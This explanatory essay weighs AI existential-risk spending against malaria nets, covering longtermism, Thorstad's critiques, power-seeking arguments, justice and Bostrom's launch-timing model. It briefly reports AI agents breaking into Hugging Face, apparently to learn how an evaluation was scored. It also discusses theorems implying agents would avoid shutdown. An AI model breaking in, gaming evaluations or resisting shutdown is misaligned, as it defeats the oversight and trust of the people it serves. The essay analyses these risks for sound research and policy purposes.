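A programme can pass the American government's test and still be a poor choice for a donor. To pass, the $10 billion for AI would need to cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000, but to save as many lives as the same money spent on malaria nets, it would need to cut the risk by 1 in 2,500. The package as a whole would cost about $80,000 for each life saved worldwide, or $16,000 if it cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Either is less than American road safety spends per life saved, but more than malaria prevention does.

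### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are close to the best for the far future (roughly everything more than a century away), and that most of the benefit of those options comes then.

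They use mosquito nets as their benchmark for near-term good. At $4,000 a life, $100 saves 0.025 lives. They concede that some speculative project might do better, but think their conclusion would hold even with a much higher benchmark, because the future could be so large. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, with 10 billion people in each century, about 10<sup>14</sup> people (100 trillion) are still to come. If digital minds spread across the galaxy, the number could reach 10<sup>45</sup>. Even a 50% chance that there will be no future people would only halve the expected number.

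*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives an example involving AI in which £1 billion cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. If 100 trillion people are still to come, a £10,000 donation does as much good as saving 10,000 lives, whereas the best health charities would save about four with the same money. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the donation saves 0.8 of a life, a fifth of what the health charities achieve. So in this example, whether the donation does more good than giving to health charities depends entirely on whether we count future people. Counting them lowers the reduction in risk that $1 billion must achieve to break even from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 500 million.

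Many people reject the premise. On a person-affecting view, morality is about making people's lives good, and nothing is lost when someone never comes to exist. Greaves and colleagues reply that AI could have lasting effects other than extinction. AI systems with bad values could shape the lives of people who will exist in any case, and copies of those systems could last indefinitely. This reply applies to a permanent dictatorship run by AI, but not to a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive.

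Shulman and Thornley object that the argument would require policies that voters in a democracy would not accept. If losing future generations is an overwhelming loss, a government should impose extreme hardship on its citizens to make extinction very slightly less likely. It might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave.

### Why a dangerous future may be worth less

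The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the longtermists' moral assumptions in *High risk, low reward* and still reaches a different result. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

The future is worth nearly 1,000 centuries like this one if the risk is 0.1% a century, but only four if the risk is 20%. Someone who thinks humanity is in great and permanent danger should expect little future to save. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk per century is high, because survivors will face the same danger in the next century.

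If each century has 10 billion people and a 20% risk, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives. Spending $1 billion then breaks even if it reduces this century's risk by 1 in 250,000. Counting future people still makes prevention more valuable than counting only present people, but not overwhelmingly so.

The result changes if the danger falls soon. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

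| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, greater wealth or settling other planets would reduce the danger so quickly. He leaves aside the possibility that AI would, perhaps by putting civilization under one authority able to manage every other risk. This is a large omission for AI risk, because many people who fear an AI takeover expect a well-behaved superintelligence to make the world much safer. If they are right, the dangerous period could last only decades. But MacAskill and Taylor count extreme concentration of power as a way of losing most of the future's value, so a world made safe by a single authority may not be a good one.

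Thorstad's models do not weaken the case for reducing existential risk for the sake of people alive today. He allows that some of this work may be cheap enough to be worthwhile for their sake alone.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on how people should treat very small probabilities. Multiplying probabilities by stakes can lead to absurd choices. By this method, you should give your wallet to a stranger who promises to save 10<sup>45</sup> lives in return, even if the promise has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. One response is to ignore any chance below some limit, such as one in a million.

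If the surveyed researchers are roughly right, an AI catastrophe is more than a remote possibility, but any one donation has only a tiny chance of preventing it. At the break-even rate, a $5,000 gift lowers the risk by 1 in 8 billion. If one donor should ignore so small a chance, so should all 200,000 donors who make up the $1 billion, although together they would prevent as many deaths on average as the nets. It makes more sense to apply any cutoff for ignoring small chances to the whole effort. Government agencies already act on small chances, and in the surveys behind their valuations of life, people often state what they would pay to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk.

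A billion dollars' worth of nets would almost always save roughly 200,000 people, while safety work at the break-even rate would make no difference in 39,999 cases out of 40,000. A donor who wants to be confident of helping somebody can reasonably choose the nets. That preference is hard to justify from the point of view of the people at risk, because on average the same number of them would die either way.

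A more serious problem is that even people working on AI safety cannot tell whether spending $1 billion on it would cut the risk by 1 in 4,000 or 1 in 4 million, or be sure that it wouldn't raise the risk. GiveWell (2017) considers an organisation's track record and the strength of the evidence as well as cost-effectiveness estimates. A donor who did the same would mark safety work down heavily. If they gave the 1 in 4,000 estimate a 10% chance of being right and assumed the money would otherwise achieve nothing, the expected reduction in risk would be 1 in 40,000.

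So the argument for reducing AI risk is an extreme case of this problem only when it relies on 10<sup>45</sup> future people to make up for a negligible chance of success, not when it is based on the interests of people alive today.

### Whether AI would seek power

Many estimates of the danger assume that capable AI systems would try to gain power because power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reasoning runs together three claims:

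1. Power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals.
2. Many kinds of agent would pursue power.
3. Many would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The third claim does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

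One argument for the third claim is that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly come from very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

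That is weak evidence, because GPT-4o is an old model and what a model writes in a conversation does not establish how it would behave as an agent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July could presumably have explained why break-ins are wrong. But that incident also fits Thorstad's distinction, since the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an evaluation was scored, which is very different from seeking permanent control over humanity.

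Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under most ways of reassigning rewards among possible outcomes, an agent does at least as well by keeping its options open. Being switched off removes nearly all its options, so most of these agents would avoid it. Thorstad objects that this result is based on the goals an agent might have had, not those that training is likely to produce. Most rearrangements of his own values would have him rob or murder an old woman rather than help her across the road, but that does not make him likely to do it. His objection is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a prediction. It is less reassuring about training because, as Thorstad accepts, it is difficult to detect what goals a system has learned.

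Thorstad shows that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, not that AI would be safe. If that persuades someone to lower their estimate of the risk from 10% to 1%, $1 billion has to remove 1/400 of the danger instead of 1/4,000 to lower the risk by the same amount. That makes prevention a worse investment but not an absurd one. The risk that people will use AI to commit mass murder or seize power also remains, since it does not depend on what goals AI systems have. Thorstad concludes only that such doubts may make poverty, global health, climate change and the immediate harms of AI relatively more attractive causes.

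### The claims of justice

Counting expected deaths ignores who caused an injury. If a company's software unlawfully rejects a woman's job application because of her sex, the company owes her a remedy. Paying for mosquito nets or AI safety research would not meet that obligation, however many lives it saved. She is an identifiable person with a claim against a particular company, and most people think such claims are more than interests to add to a total.

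This argument is strong when applied to what companies owe their victims and what courts and regulators must enforce. It is weaker for a foundation that has injured nobody and is deciding whom to help. Compensation should also come from the wrongdoer, so it often doesn't compete with catastrophe prevention for money. The two do compete when one agency has to use the same investigators for both.

Whether a victim can be identified seems to matter less than whether someone wronged them. People who would die in a catastrophe have names too. At $6 a bed net and $5,500 per life saved, about 900 nets save one child, and nobody knows which child, even afterward.

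Some moral theories, however, give a reason to favour the children because they compare the strongest individual claims instead of adding everyone's together. Each net reduces a child's risk of death by roughly 1 in 900, whereas $1 billion of safety work at the break-even rate reduces each person's risk by 1 in 40,000. Under these theories, the children come first even though both options save the same number of lives on average.

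Greaves and colleagues argue that people have a duty to help the far future. They compare a child who wants her football back from a shallow pond with a child who is drowning in it. Nobody has to wade in for the football, but everyone must save the drowning child, because her life is at stake and the rescuer would only get wet. The example shows that a large enough benefit can outweigh a small sacrifice by the helper, but not that the helper may neglect what they owe to somebody else.

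Justice can also be a reason to prevent catastrophe. A company that exposes 8 billion people to a risk of death without their consent arguably wrongs them even if the catastrophe never happens. This supports making AI companies pay for precautions, however donors choose to spend their own money.

### The people who would die waiting

Slowing AI down might also cost lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure many of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching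 now raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. If safety work reduces the risk every year, people should wait as long as each year's reduction in risk outweighs that year's deaths. Bostrom's basic model gives these waiting times.

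| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is rarely worthwhile when safety work makes little progress, and the wait is short when progress is rapid. Under many assumptions, Bostrom favours moving quickly until AI is capable enough and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

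The model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, but at 170,000 deaths a day, about 1 in 130 people die each year. With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, that lower rate would lengthen the best wait from eight months to roughly ten years, or somewhat less because today's population will grow older.

The larger criticism is that Bostrom leaves out future people. He acknowledges this in an opening note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, explaining that he set that analysis aside to keep the paper from growing longer. A year's delay means about 62 million deaths. If we compare numbers of deaths and count only people alive today, the delay must lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If we also count 100 trillion future people, lowering the risk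 by 1 in 1.6 million is enough.

Bostrom's argument matters much more for deciding whether to pause AI development than for deciding how much to spend on safety. Faster safety work lowers the risk and makes it reasonable to launch sooner, so even someone who accepts his whole argument has reason to fund that work.

### Where the date enters

An earlier or later forecast changes several of the numbers in the comparison, but not whether future people matter or what a company owes its victims.

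Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over a century, and assume that the combined risk from all the sources they consider is the same in every decade. For AI alone, that is about 1% a decade. But Ord reached 10% by combining a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrived. Averaging an early and a late forecaster gave a 50% chance of arrival within ten years. With Ord's 20%, that would put the whole 10% risk into the next decade. Using the late forecaster alone would make the decade's risk 5%, and using the early one would make it 15%. A government that plans ten years ahead should therefore care a great deal about when human-level AI will arrive.

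For people alive today, an early catastrophe is also worse than a late one. Someone with 40 years left would lose 35 of them if it came in five years, but only 20 if it came in 20 years. The last column below shows Jones's model with a 5% risk and every year's lost consumption counted.

| Years until the danger | Jones's result, 1% risk | Recalculated, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP a year | 17% |
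| 10 | 15.8% | 8% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 1.5% |

A longtermist has less reason to care whether a catastrophe happens in 2030 or 2050, since losing 100 trillion future people would be about as bad in either year.

**The chance that research finishes in time.** Suppose $1 billion of research takes five years and would then cut the risk by 1 in 20,000, twice the break-even rate. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving first, the expected reduction is 1 in 25,000, and the research is still a better use of the money than the nets. At a 50% chance the two are equally good, and above that the nets are better. So an earlier arrival date can make a particular project less worthwhile even though it makes the danger more urgent.

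Short AI timelines hardly weaken the case for malaria nets unless catastrophe is very likely. If there is a 10% chance that everyone will die in ten years, the expected gain from saving a child from malaria falls from 60 years of life to 55. Short timelines weaken the case for schooling more, because AI could make a ten-year-old's skills worthless by the time they start work, even if everything goes well. The value of schooling therefore depends on the chance that such AI arrives, which is much higher than the chance that AI kills everyone.

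### Dividing a budget between moral views

Better forecasts will not settle the moral disagreements, and many people are unsure of their own views. Suppose a foundation with $100 million gives a 50% probability to the view that only the welfare of people alive today matters, 30% to the view that future people matter equally, and 20% to the view that justice for people AI has already harmed comes first. The foundation would spend the whole budget on bed nets if it were certain of the first view, on AI safety if it were certain of the second, and on legal help if it were certain of the third. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases.

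| Rule | Nets | AI safety | Legal help | What the foundation gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the most probable view | $100m | 0 | 0 | Everything that matters on views with an even chance of being right |
| Maximize expected value across views | 0 | $100m | 0 | Protection against whichever view has the largest numbers |
| Divide in proportion to probability | $50m | $30m | $20m | Some of the good that any one view could do with the whole budget |
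| Meet duties of justice first, then follow the most probable view | $80m | 0 | $20m | Anything for future people, and a clear answer to where the duties end |

Maximizing expected value requires a common scale, and nobody knows how many lives saved are equal to one injustice put right. It also favors longtermism almost automatically. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, safety work does 2,500 times as much good as the best health charities if future people count, so a foundation that gave longtermism only a 0.1% probability would still spend everything on safety. Some people accept this, while others think the rule has the same fault as in Pascal's mugging, where a tiny chance of an enormous reward justifies handing a stranger your wallet.

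Proportional division avoids that result and is easy to explain, but it can miss projects that several views support. Suppose that independent audits of AI companies are worth 70% as much as AI safety research on the longtermist view, and 70% as much as legal help on the justice view. If the foundation spends the two views' combined $50 million on audits, the result is worth as much as $35 million of safety research on the first view and $35 million of legal help on the second, compared with $30 million and $20 million if the money is divided. Bargaining can find such deals, but the outcome depends on what each view would receive if no deal were reached, so the foundation has to choose a fair starting point first.

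Coefficient Giving supports several causes. It has committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, alongside its much larger spending on AI safety.

Governments need a rule that citizens with different moral views can accept. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund every measure against catastrophe that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Longtermists could then try to persuade voters to pay for extras, such as refuges to help civilization recover. Longtermists would give up the most extreme precautions, but Shulman and Thornley think this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The policy would do little for people who claim that someone wronged them, because the result of a cost-benefit test does not depend on who caused the harm.

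A new forecast affects these rules differently. Under proportional division, the foundation should keep the same shares, because its confidence in each moral view doesn't depend on when AI arrives. It should change how it spends the $30 million, perhaps by moving money from a five-year research programme to security work that could finish next year. Under the expected-value rule, the foundation might move the whole $100 million if the new date meant no safety project would finish in time.
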